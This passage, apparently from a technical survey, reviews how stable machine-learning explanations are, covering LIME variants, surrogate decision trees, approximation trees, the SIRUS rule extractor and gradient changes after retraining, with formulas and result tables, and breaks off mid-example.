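A later method, *GLIME* (2023), draws its samples close to the input instead of drawing them everywhere and giving the distant ones little weight. The paper proves that LIME's coefficients settle if the number of samples grows in proportion to a product that includes $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. That factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at a width of 0.25. This many samples is enough, but LIME may need far fewer in practice.

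A comparison in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, suggests that better sampling, as in GLIME, can improve the surrogate's fit with almost no loss of stability. GLIME had a higher average $R^2$ than ordinary linear LIME on all eight data sets, for example 0.465 against 0.297 on Californian house prices. Its stability, measured as the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, was within 0.01 of LIME's on every data set.

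### Drawing more samples

The simplest way to make LIME steadier is to use more variants, but the analyst doesn't know in advance how many she needs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide. LIME often selects features with the lasso, a method that adds them one at a time, choosing whichever is most correlated with the part of the output it hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares the top two candidates at each step. If their estimated correlations are $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$, it accepts the leader only if

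$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{s}^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{s}^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap with $n$ samples and $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have sampling error of its own.

If the gap between two features is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs to rank them and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 samples give a gap of 0.8 standard errors and 95% confidence requires 1.645, S-LIME draws about $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.8)^2 \approx 4{,}200$ samples. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. No number of samples is enough to rank two equally important features, so the analyst has to set a maximum.

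Near-ties between feature weights can make the order of selection unreliable even in very simple models. Zhou and colleagues ran the lasso on an exactly linear function of three independent features with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples, it selected the last two in the wrong order in about 20% of runs.

They also ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on 50 breast cancer cases and 50 hospital patients. The breast cancer model was a random forest with 30 features. For the hospital patients, a recurrent neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements in each of 24 hours, or 600 features in total. The table shows the average Jaccard index between runs, for the top feature alone and for the top five.

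| | LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

Two lists of five features that share four have a Jaccard index of 0.67. An average of 0.34 means two explanations of the same sepsis prediction typically shared only two or three of their five features.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the test, because LIME had 1,000 samples per explanation while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. Ordinary LIME with 100,000 samples might have done as well. S-LIME's advantage is that it stops sampling early when the choice is easy. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a recurrent network, in which case more samples only make a poor explanation repeatable.

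How much LIME varies also depends on the black box and on the input. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forest with a support vector machine, LIME's top-five score for one breast cancer case was only 0.18. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated LIME 10 times per case on building energy use data. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection but varied more for a neural network's energy predictions near the boundaries between building types.

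Another approach is to fit many surrogates and combine them. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, fitted 100 to 200 surrogates to resampled sets of perturbed images and used each surrogate to rank the regions of the image. The rankings agreed more when each surrogate was fitted to more perturbed images. Adding surrogates didn't increase agreement, but it gave a more precise estimate of how much the rankings disagreed. Averaging across surrogates can still make the final ranking more stable, but users should also know if the individual surrogates disagree.

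Schulz and colleagues also kept the perturbed images fixed and took the predictions from one of five separately trained networks, chosen at random. The coefficients varied again, this time only because the networks differed. More sampling from a single network would not have revealed that variation.

LIME looks more stable in later results than it did in 2021. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a stability of 0.997 for ordinary LIME on the same breast cancer data, but it uses a different black box and a different measure. Its measure, cosine similarity, depends mostly on the large coefficients, while the Jaccard index used in 2021 falls whenever a minor feature drops out of the top five. The 2026 paper also reports 0.995 for S-LIME, but it describes S-LIME as adjusting the kernel width. The original S-LIME adjusts the number of samples, so the paper may not have tested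 that method.

The same comparison includes DLIME, which fits its surrogate to a cluster of real training examples rather than random samples. It scores 1.000 on every data set because nothing varies between runs. Its $R^2$ on Californian house prices is 0.260, below that of ordinary LIME. An analyst could test DLIME's stability only by changing the training examples it uses.

### Trees in place of linear models

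If a linear surrogate fits the black box badly, the analyst can use a more flexible one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares linear models with two kinds of tree. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary decision tree, but gradual transitions replace its sharp thresholds, and further training adjusts these transitions to match the black box. The black box in these experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. Each cell in the table gives stability, then $R^2$.

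| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.997 / 0.527 | 0.986 / 0.686 | 0.991 / 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.994 / 0.554 | 0.997 / 0.777 | 0.943 / 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.999 / 0.321 | 0.997 / 0.395 | 0.998 / 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.980 / 0.243 | 0.961 / 0.440 | 0.816 / 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.984 / 0.362 | 0.983 / 0.556 | 0.931 / 0.632 |
| Californian housing | 0.999 / 0.297 | 0.999 / 0.890 | 0.973 / 0.960 |
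| Diabetes | 0.999 / 0.886 | 0.999 / 0.562 | 0.998 / 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.998 / 0.865 | 0.996 / 0.506 | 0.990 / 0.713 |

Linear surrogates are the most stable, or close to it, on every data set, but they have the worst fit on six of the eight. On the Californian data, the linear explanations hardly change between runs, yet they capture less than a third of the variation in the network's output. An ordinary tree is just as stable there and fits far better. On the Ames housing data, however, the linear model is both the most stable and the best fit.

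The lowest stability score, 0.816 on handwritten digits, may also be worse than it looks. The paper gives the range of its cosine measure as 0 to 1, which is correct only if no importance is negative, and two lists of 64 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The paper suggests that some variation is useful because it raises the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation. This helps only analysts who run the method several times and compare the fit, and most users will see just one explanation.

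*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026) tested trees, random forests and ridge regression as surrogates for four classifiers of network traffic. It repeated each explanation 30 times with 5,000 samples and compared the top 10 features. The tree surrogates' $R^2$ was nearly 1 under several sampling schemes, while ridge regression's fell as low as 0.047.

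Stability depended heavily on how Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene drew the samples. With a tree surrogate, the Jaccard index was 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier under Pareto sampling, which produces many small values and a few very large ones, and 0.71 for a decision tree classifier under normal sampling. But the experiment covered only one network record from each of three traffic classes, so these figures may not hold for other records. A random forest is itself too complicated to read, and the near-perfect fit is less impressive if they measured it on the samples used for fitting, because a deep enough tree can memorise those.

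### Dividing an image into regions

For images, LIME's features are regions that it hides or leaves visible, so its explanation depends on how it divides the image. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They repeated LIME on the same image with the same regions and measured the rank correlation between runs. They also measured how quickly the network's confidence recovered as they revealed the regions in LIME's order of importance. Faster recovery suggests that LIME found regions the network uses.

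| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC (compact groups of pixels) | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

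Part of the difference comes from the number of regions. A 4 × 4 grid has only 16 coefficients to estimate, while a 30 × 10 grid can add as many as 300 to the coefficients for the text boxes. Stability fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues made the background grid finer. A coarse grid gives more stable explanations, but it may put an invoice number and a company logo in the same cell.

The surrogate that treats the whole background as one region has the highest $R^2$ in the table and is fairly stable, but its recovery score is among the lowest. It therefore passed both of the usual checks, fit and stability, even though it ranked the regions poorly.

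Filling hidden image regions with more realistic content doesn't necessarily make LIME's explanations more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed 10 explanations for each of 100 images and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, while two variants that fill the hidden regions with generated image content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

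### Changing the input as well

Other experiments alter the input. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, compared explanations of 70 photographs with explanations of blurred, compressed or otherwise distorted copies. They kept only pairs for which the network's two most likely classes were the same for both images. The distortion can alter the boundaries of the image regions LIME uses as well as the network's outputs, and LIME draws new samples for each copy, so the comparison combines several sources of change.

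Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez then replaced LIME's usual distance with measures of how different two images look to people. The average squared difference between explanations fell from 1,181 to 739 with one such measure and to 756 with another. But changing the distance also changes the weights on the samples, which can shrink all the coefficients, especially with a ridge penalty. If every coefficient were about 21% smaller, the average would fall from 1,181 to 739 even if the explanations were no more stable. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez don't report how well the surrogates fitted the network, so it is hard to rule this out.

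Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, used three methods that calculate feature attributions from a network's internal values, without fitting a surrogate. They left out LIME because of its known instability. The three methods involve no random sampling, so repeating them on the same input would give the same explanation. The researchers instead explained at least 100 slightly altered copies of each input, all with the same predicted class as the original, and averaged the rank correlations with the original explanation.

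Vascotto and colleagues mainly wanted to keep the perturbed copies realistic. They grouped similar real cases and found the most central case in each group. They then moved each input slightly, by 5% by default, towards the central case of a nearby group, which tends to preserve the relationships between features.

The realistic copies gave higher stability scores than random noise. Vascotto and colleagues had listed this as a property a good measure should have, so the result doesn't independently confirm that the scores are right. The two procedures may also change the input by different amounts, and smaller changes would raise the scores too.

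A separate check compared the stability scores with disagreement between three networks trained on the same task. On home-equity credit data, the networks disagreed on 44% of the cases with unstable explanations but only 18% of those with stable ones. On a data set of dried beans, the figures were 4.4% and 4.7%, so the stability score didn't help identify doubtful predictions there. Random noise sometimes worked better than the realistic copies. On census income data, noise scored 0.83 at separating the cases where the networks agreed from those where they disagreed, and the realistic copies scored 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

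## Tests of decision trees and rule-based explanations

Two linear surrogates for the same loan data each have one weight for income, one for credit score and so on, so an analyst can compare them by subtracting the weights. Trees and rule sets cannot be compared this way because their structure can change between fits. One fit may produce six rules and the next nine, and a feature can appear in several rules or in none. The analyst first has to decide which parts of the two explanations correspond, and that decision can determine whether the surrogate looks stable.

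### Ways to compare rules and trees

Rule match, which Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2020, counts the identical rules in two surrogates. Suppose one surrogate contains the rule "if age is at least 45, approve" and the refitted one contains "if age is at least 46, approve". These rules aren't identical, so they add nothing to the count. But if 15 of 1,000 applicants are exactly 45, the two rules give the same result for the other 985.

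A raw count also depends on the number of rules. Six shared rules are most of a set of seven but only a tenth of a set of sixty. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two sets of rules, and let $C(r)$ be the cases that meet the conditions of rule $r$. The main alternatives are:

- **Dice and Jaccard overlap.** The Dice index is $\dfrac{2|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$ and the Jaccard index is $\dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$. Two sets of ten rules that share seven score 0.70 by Dice and 0.54 by Jaccard, so figures from the two aren't comparable.
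- **Shared features.** The same formulas work on the features that each set uses. They ignore direction, so a rule that rejects low incomes and a rule that rejects high ones count as agreeing.
- **Tolerance for thresholds.** Two rules match if they have the same features, directions and label, and if each pair of thresholds satisfies $|t - t'| \leq \varepsilon s_j$, where $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. Sorting thresholds into bins is simpler, but 45 and 46 can still fall on either side of a bin's edge.
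- **Cases covered.** The overlap is $\dfrac{|C(r) \cap C(r')|}{|C(r) \cup C(r')|}$, or 97% for the two age rules. Like fidelity, it depends on the data and can't tell perfectly correlated features apart.
- **Identical structure.** Two trees match if they use the same feature at every split down to a given depth. Some researchers require the same thresholds too. If each split recurs 95% of the time, independently of the others, a tree with seven splits recurs 70% of the time and a tree with 31 splits only 20%.

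*A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020), by Margot and Luta, scores the accuracy, stability and simplicity of algorithms that learn trees or rules directly from data. Margot and Luta call their stability score "purely syntactical and quite restrictive", and suggest comparing rules by the cases they cover instead. Their simplicity score has a similar weakness, because it rates 100 rules with one condition each the same as one rule with 100 conditions.

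### Whether a new sample would choose the same split

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) studied trees fitted to a fixed black box. They aimed to generate enough pseudo-data at each node that a tree fitted to a fresh sample would very probably choose the same split. S-LIME later used the same idea to choose features for a linear surrogate.

A tree-growing program prefers splits that produce two groups with fairly uniform labels. Let a split send a share $\pi_l$ of the cases to the left and $\pi_r$ to the right, and let $\theta_{l,j}$ and $\theta_{r,j}$ be the average probabilities that the black box gives to class $j$ in each group. The Gini index of the split is

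$$g = 1 - \pi_l \sum_j \theta_{l,j}^2 - \pi_r \sum_j \theta_{r,j}^2,$$

and lower is better. Suppose that splitting the bank's applicants on credit score gives two equal groups with average approval probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its Gini index is 0.320. A split on income gives 79% and 21%, for an index of 0.332. Credit score wins by 0.012, and the analyst needs to know how easily another sample could reverse that.

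Let $\hat\Delta = \hat g_1 - \hat g_2$ be the estimated gap from $n$ pseudo-data points, with split 1 in the lead, so that $\hat\Delta$ is negative. For large $n$ the estimate is roughly normal around the true gap, with some variance $\sigma^2/n$. A fresh sample of the same size gives another estimate, $\hat\Delta^*$. As in S-LIME, the variance of the difference is twice as large:

$$\hat\Delta^* - \hat\Delta \sim N\left(0, \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

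The fresh sample favours the other split if $\hat\Delta^*$ is positive. Given the first sample, the probability of that is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\Delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Keeping $p$ below a chosen level $\alpha$ requires

$$\hat\Delta < -Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile, or 1.645 for 5%.

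The inequality printed in the 2018 paper lacks the minus sign. As printed, it would accept any leading split, however small its advantage. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016), an earlier version of the work, has the same inequality but defines $Z$ as the inverse of the cumulative distribution function, so $Z_{0.05}$ is −1.645 and the inequality is correct. The 2018 paper changed the definition but kept the inequality. The experiments evidently used the right sign, since the printed version would never have required extra data.

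If the leading split fails the test, the program enlarges the sample to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2.$$

With 10,000 points and a $p$ of 0.2, $Z_p$ is 0.842, so reaching a $p$ of 0.05 takes about 38,200 points. The estimated gap changes as new points come in, so the program may have to repeat this step several times.

A real tree has many candidate splits, so Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add up the values of $p$ for all the rivals to get an upper limit on the chance that any of them would be chosen instead in a fresh sample. They consider only thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the original training data, so the list of candidates stays the same however much pseudo-data the program generates. Without a fixed list, two trees would almost never have identical thresholds.

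As in S-LIME, ties make a maximum sample size necessary, and a program that reaches it chooses the split that is ahead at that point. Even if two splits are exactly equal, one of them passes the test at the 5% level about 2% of the time, and each enlargement of the sample adds another chance of this error.

### A hundred trees from one forest

In their first experiment, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker used a random forest of 100 trees as the black box, trained on 1,000 simulated points with five features. They grew 100 five-layer surrogate trees from this forest at each of three limits on the number of pseudo-data points per split: 10,000, 100,000 and a million. All 100 surrogates had the same structure only when the limit was a million. The surrogates agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, and raising the limit barely changed this, so an analyst who checked only fidelity would have had no reason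 to use more than 10,000 points.

The next experiment used eight real data sets, with six-layer trees and up to 500,000 points per split. For comparison, other trees were grown from a single fixed sample nine times the size of the training data. Two trees counted as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched. The table gives results from 100 trees of each kind.

| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, with the test | Copies of the commonest tree, with the test |
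|---|---|---|---|
| Depression survey | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The depression survey had 88 questions and 836 respondents, and clinicians wanted a shorter version. The most common tree reaches a result after at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. With a fixed sample, each of the 100 runs would have produced a different questionnaire. Even for this small survey, some splits needed the full 500,000 points.

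An 86% success rate is far higher than the test guarantees. The test allowed a 10% chance of a different choice at each split. If all 31 splits in a full six-layer tree had that chance independently, the same tree would recur only about 4% of the time. Adding up the values of $p$ overstates the risk, because rival splits are often close variants of each other.

The comparison doesn't show that the test is better than simply using a large sample. For the survey, the fixed sample had about 4,500 points for the whole tree, while the test could use up to 500,000 for each split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect that a fixed sample with enough points at every split would do about as well. The test's advantage is that it determines how many points each split needs.

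On the binary data sets, the trees from fixed samples agreed with the forest about as often as the more stable trees did. This is a problem for the claim in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) that a simple model reflects the complex model's statistical properties as long as the approximation is good. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* fits simple models to random forests, neural networks and control policies. For the depression survey, 100 similarly good approximations had 100 different structures, so fidelity alone couldn't show which questions most affected the forest's predictions. DFKI's catalogue lists the 2017 paper among works that compare global explanations from repeated runs.

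A tree's structure matters most when someone draws a conclusion from a single split. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also fitted a tree to a forest that predicted reoffending from 7,214 criminal records in Florida, and proposed examining it for racial bias. One of the tree's lower splits is on whether the defendant is African American. The paper doesn't report how often that split recurs, which an investigator would want to know.

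A surrogate can also reproduce quirks that the forest picked up from its own training data. To limit this, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker stop splitting a group when chance in the training sample could explain the differences among the forest's predictions within it. In 500 simulated data sets whose true pattern needed exactly one split, this rule allowed the first split in 497 and never allowed a second. On the survey and the criminal records, the forests' predictions varied by more than chance would explain even within groups at the bottom of the tree, so the surrogates had left out part of what the forests had learned.

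The journal version, *Approximation trees* (2024), adds an experiment closer to the 2020 stability test, because it also changes the real inputs behind the pseudo-data. Each of 100 runs started from a different resample of 1,000 points. One method generated additional points by adding random noise to the resample, while the other grew an ordinary tree on the resample alone. The first method produced more stable and more faithful surrogates, but it also used the split test and more data, so the noise may not be the only cause of the improvement.

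### Rule lists and formulas

The split test works only for programs that build a tree one split at a time. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) compares whole surrogates instead, so its test also works for rule lists and formulas.

1. The program produces many candidate surrogates, for example by growing 100 trees on separate sets of pseudo-data.
2. It groups the candidates by structure. Trees belong together if they use the same feature at every split, whatever the thresholds.
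3. On a new sample, it finds the candidate in each group that best matches the black box, and then the best of these.
4. It estimates the chance that another sample would favour a different group. If the chance is too high, it starts again with more data.

If the winner's average error is lower than a rival's by $d$, and the difference in error has variance $\hat\sigma^2$ across inputs, the required sample size is

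$$n' > \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2\, \hat\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

At the 5% level, a lead of one hundredth of a standard deviation requires about 54,000 points.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker trained one random forest on mammography records and another on breast cancer cell measurements, then ran the procedure 100 times on each. The surrogates were trees with up to three levels of splits, falling rule lists with up to three rules, and short algebraic formulas. A falling rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the predicted risk decreases from each rule to the next. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared when the procedure used 1,000 points, and when it used the test and up to 100,000 points.

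| Surrogate | Mammography, 1,000 points | Mammography, with the test | Breast cancer, 1,000 points | Breast cancer, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

At 1,000 points, some trees that look different are equivalent. The most common mammography tree, which appeared in 44% of runs, splits first on whether the mass has an irregular shape, then on whether its margin is well defined. Another tree, which appeared in 18% of runs, uses these two features in the opposite order. Both features are yes-or-no, and the third-level splits also correspond, so the two trees divide patients into the same eight groups. Only two of their seven splits match by position, although both trees use the same six features. Counted as one explanation, they make up 62% of runs.

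The error test can't reliably distinguish two such trees, because they can make identical predictions. The 100% figure is therefore probably due partly to the tree-growing program, which selects the first split without considering later ones and consistently selects irregular shape once the samples are large.

In rule lists, the order of the rules affects predictions. The two most common complete lists reported for mammography at 1,000 points contain the same three rules, so their rule match is perfect, but they start with different rules. A patient who meets the conditions of both rules gets her risk from whichever comes first. The list that appeared in 21% of small-sample runs appeared in only 1% of runs with the test, while the list that had appeared in 19% rose to 94%. Running a small-sample method many times and keeping the most common answer may therefore not give the answer that is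 most common with larger samples.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also ran the 2018 method on both data sets. For breast cancer, its most common tree appeared in only 14% of runs, compared with 69% in the 2018 experiment, although these trees were shallower and their thresholds didn't have to match. The limit of 100,000 points was a fifth of the earlier one, and the pseudo-data were generated differently. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suggest that testing one split at a time also controls the overall risk less well, because each choice depends on the ones above it.

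With deeper trees of seven levels of splits, even the new method gave no visible gain in stability on the breast cancer data. The data has 30 features, so a full tree with three levels can arrange them in about 22 billion ways, and one with seven levels in about $10^{187}$. Many of these trees predict almost equally well, and telling them apart would require an impractically large sample.

Drawing each feature independently made three-level trees more stable, because the candidates disagreed more often on unusual combinations of values. Some of those combinations would rarely occur in practice, as with Turney's uniform inputs.

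### Separating features from thresholds

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, keep the black box fixed and measure each split's stability in two stages. They first estimate how often repeated samples choose each feature, then how much the threshold varies among samples that choose the same feature. If 90 of 100 samples split on credit score, with thresholds between 640 and 660, and the other 10 split on income, the analyst can see that the credit score threshold hardly moves but the feature sometimes changes. Exact matching would combine these two results into a single low score.

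Their program repeats the choice of feature and threshold at each split and keeps the most common result. This matters most near the top of the tree, because a small change in the first threshold alters the data available to every split below it.

Lu and Lee also prove that a split converges to the best one as the pseudo-data grow, under three assumptions: there is a single best split, the pseudo-data cover the input space uniformly, and the program chooses each split greedily. They argue that exact ties are rare in practice, and harmless because either split is equally good. That is reasonable if the tree is only used for prediction, but not if a rejected applicant has to act on it. Near-ties, which were common enough in the 2018 experiments to use up half a million points, cause the same problem at any realistic sample size.

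### Rules learned directly from data

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name for classification. The method learns its rules from real outcomes instead of a black box's outputs, so changing the data changes the model itself. A stability test therefore measures how consistently the method describes the underlying pattern rather than a fixed model.

SIRUS grows a random forest of several thousand trees and keeps the rules that appear in the most trees. Every threshold must be one of the feature's deciles, the values that divide the data into ten equal parts, which makes it possible for rules from different samples to match exactly. If thresholds on a continuous feature could fall anywhere, two independent samples would have no chance of producing the same one, so any tree-based method would have a Dice index of zero.

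Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS selects the same rules every time once the sample is large enough. The proof excludes the case where a rule's long-run share of the trees exactly equals the cut-off for keeping it. With limited data, a rule whose share is close to the cut-off can still appear in some fits and not others.

They compared SIRUS with other methods on 19 public data sets. They divided each data set into ten parts, fitted a model with each part left out in turn, and averaged the share of rules that two of these models had in common. They sorted the other methods' inputs into deciles too, since those methods would otherwise have had stability scores close to zero on continuous features. In the table, the stability column is the average over the data sets, and the last column is each method's average rank for prediction error, where 1 is best.

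| Method | Type | Stability | Error rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | rules from a forest | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| BRL | Bayesian rule list | 0.66 | 4.4 |
| CBA | rules from frequent patterns | 0.57 | 5.8 |
| CART | single decision tree | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| Node harvest | rules from a forest | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| RIPPER | rules built one at a time | 0.34 | 4.9 |
| RuleFit | rules from boosted trees | 0.32 | 1.4 |

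RuleFit predicts best but is the least stable. It selects rules with the lasso, whose selections are erratic when candidates are strongly correlated, as they often are here because rules from the same collection of trees overlap heavily. SIRUS is somewhat less accurate, but the share of rules it keeps when refitted is more than twice RuleFit's.

The test is fairly lenient because any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their cases, whereas the paper defines stability for two independent samples. A stability of 0.73 means that roughly a quarter of the rules changed even though the data were mostly the same.

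SIRUS did well on a problem much like the one that troubled Turney's engineers. The data came from a semiconductor factory and included 590 measurements of each of 1,567 products, 104 of which had failed. Each run of SIRUS produced six rules, and any two runs shared four or five of them on average. SIRUS predicted failures about as well as a random forest, while a single decision tree did little better than guessing.

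Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, extended the method to numerical outcomes. On eight data sets, the new version's stability ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.59 for RuleFit and 0.23 to 0.52 for Node harvest. But this version sets its cut-off partly to bring stability close to 90%, so it is tuned on the same measure used to evaluate it. The classification version sets its cut-off using only accuracy and the number of rules.

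The highest stability score, 0.96, came from a model with a single rule. On Boston house prices, SIRUS kept six rules with a stability of 0.82 but left 30% of the variation in prices unexplained, slightly more than a single decision tree did and nearly twice as much as RuleFit did. Allowing about 50 rules reduced the unexplained share to 20%, but few people would read a list that long in full.

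## Experiments that retrain the explained model

Retraining the explained model, instead of only refitting the surrogate, may change the explanation because the model's decisions have changed. In that case, a surrogate that stayed the same would be wrong. A retraining experiment therefore tests the stability of the model as well as that of the explanation method.

### When a changed explanation is a fault

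Retraining can swap the weights of two strongly correlated features with almost no effect on the bank's decisions. Suppose the weight of standardised income falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while that of credit score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. An applicant who read an accurate explanation of the old model would expect to gain 0.8 points by raising her income by one standard deviation. If she does so, the retrained model gives her only 0.2 points.

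Whether this is a fault depends on what she wanted the explanation for. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists the benefits advocates expect from explanations, including helping people navigate the rules that govern their lives and recognise when to contest a decision. If she is contesting January's rejection, she needs the reasons from the model the bank used then, so later retraining is irrelevant. If she plans to apply again, those reasons help only if they also apply to the next model. The bank could retrain more cautiously or warn her that the advice may expire.

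Whether a changed explanation is a problem also depends on why it changed. After a recession, debts may predict default better than before, so a retrained model should rely on them more and its explanations should reflect that. A change caused only by a different random seed is harder to defend, even if the new explanation describes the new model perfectly. The explanation method is clearly at fault only when the two models respond to inputs in the same way but their explanations differ.

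### From changed data to changed gradients

Meyer and colleagues derived a limit on how much an explanation can change when someone fine-tunes a network, which means continuing its training on slightly different data. They used the gradient as the explanation, meaning the slope of the network's output with respect to each input feature. Their proof first limits the change in the network's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, then

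$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|_2 \leq \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two data sets, calculated by pairing each old data point with a new one so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. $L$ is an upper limit on how quickly the loss (the error that training minimises) changes as the inputs change. $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a ridge-like penalty on the squared size of the parameters.

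The argument has three steps:

1. Moving the inputs by $d$ on average raises the old network's loss by at most $L\,d$.
2. Weight decay makes the loss curve upwards in every direction around the new optimum, so a network at distance $r$ from that optimum has a loss at least $\gamma r^2$ higher.
3. The old network's loss on the new data is only a little above the optimum, so $r$ can't be large.

Meyer and colleagues assume that the loss is quadratic near the optimum and that training always finds a unique minimum. Neural networks violate the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing any output. They also expect $C$ to be very small. But $C$ equals $\sqrt{c/\gamma}$, where $c$ is the difference between the lowest losses on the two data sets and $\gamma$ is the weight decay, so $C$ grows as weight decay gets weaker. With $c = 0.01$ and $\gamma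 = 0.001$, $C$ is about 3.2. That is about twice the parameter change of 1.5 that they measured after fine-tuning with the same weight decay.

Their definition of $d$ uses only the inputs, so relabelling the same people would count as no change, even though labels can matter a great deal. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) studies models that predict whether defendants will fail to appear in court. The records can't show whether a defendant held in jail would have appeared, and different ways of handling these cases changed the models' explanations as well as their performance.

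The second part of the proof goes from parameters to gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\|_2 \leq K\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|_2.$$

$K$ is the average sensitivity of the gradient to the parameters along the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For a network with one hidden layer and standard normal inputs, $K$ is at most the average of $\|\theta\|_2 + \beta\,\phi(\theta)$ along that line. The path norm $\phi$ combines the products of weights along every path from an input to the output, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input.

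Explanations should therefore change less when the data shift is smaller, weight decay is stronger or the activation function is smoother. Meyer and colleagues intend the bounds to predict the direction of these effects, not their size. The bounds predict nothing for ReLU, the most common activation function, because $\beta$ is infinite. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, which creates a sharp corner at zero.

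### Retraining on noisy or newer data

Meyer and colleagues tested the predictions on three data sets. The WHO data have 2,928 records with 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 23 features, and Adult has 32,561 people with six features and a label for whether their income is above $50,000. In each trial on HELOC and Adult, they trained one base network on the original data and ten more on copies with different random noise. On the WHO data, they trained the base network on records from before 2012 and a second network on the full data set, which includes those records. All results are averages over ten trials.

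The networks had five layers of 50 units. In the main comparison, Meyer and colleagues trained every new network from scratch but gave it the same random starting values as the base network. They then explained both networks' predictions on unaltered test cases and compared the $k$ features with the largest scores. They measured sign agreement, which is the share of top-$k$ features that appear in both explanations with the same sign, and also used two yes-or-no measures. Consistent direction of contribution requires every feature in either top-$k$ set to have the same sign in both explanations. Signed-set agreement requires the two top-$k$ sets to contain the same features with the same signs, in any order.

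Suppose an applicant gets these scores:

| | Income | Credit score | Debts | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
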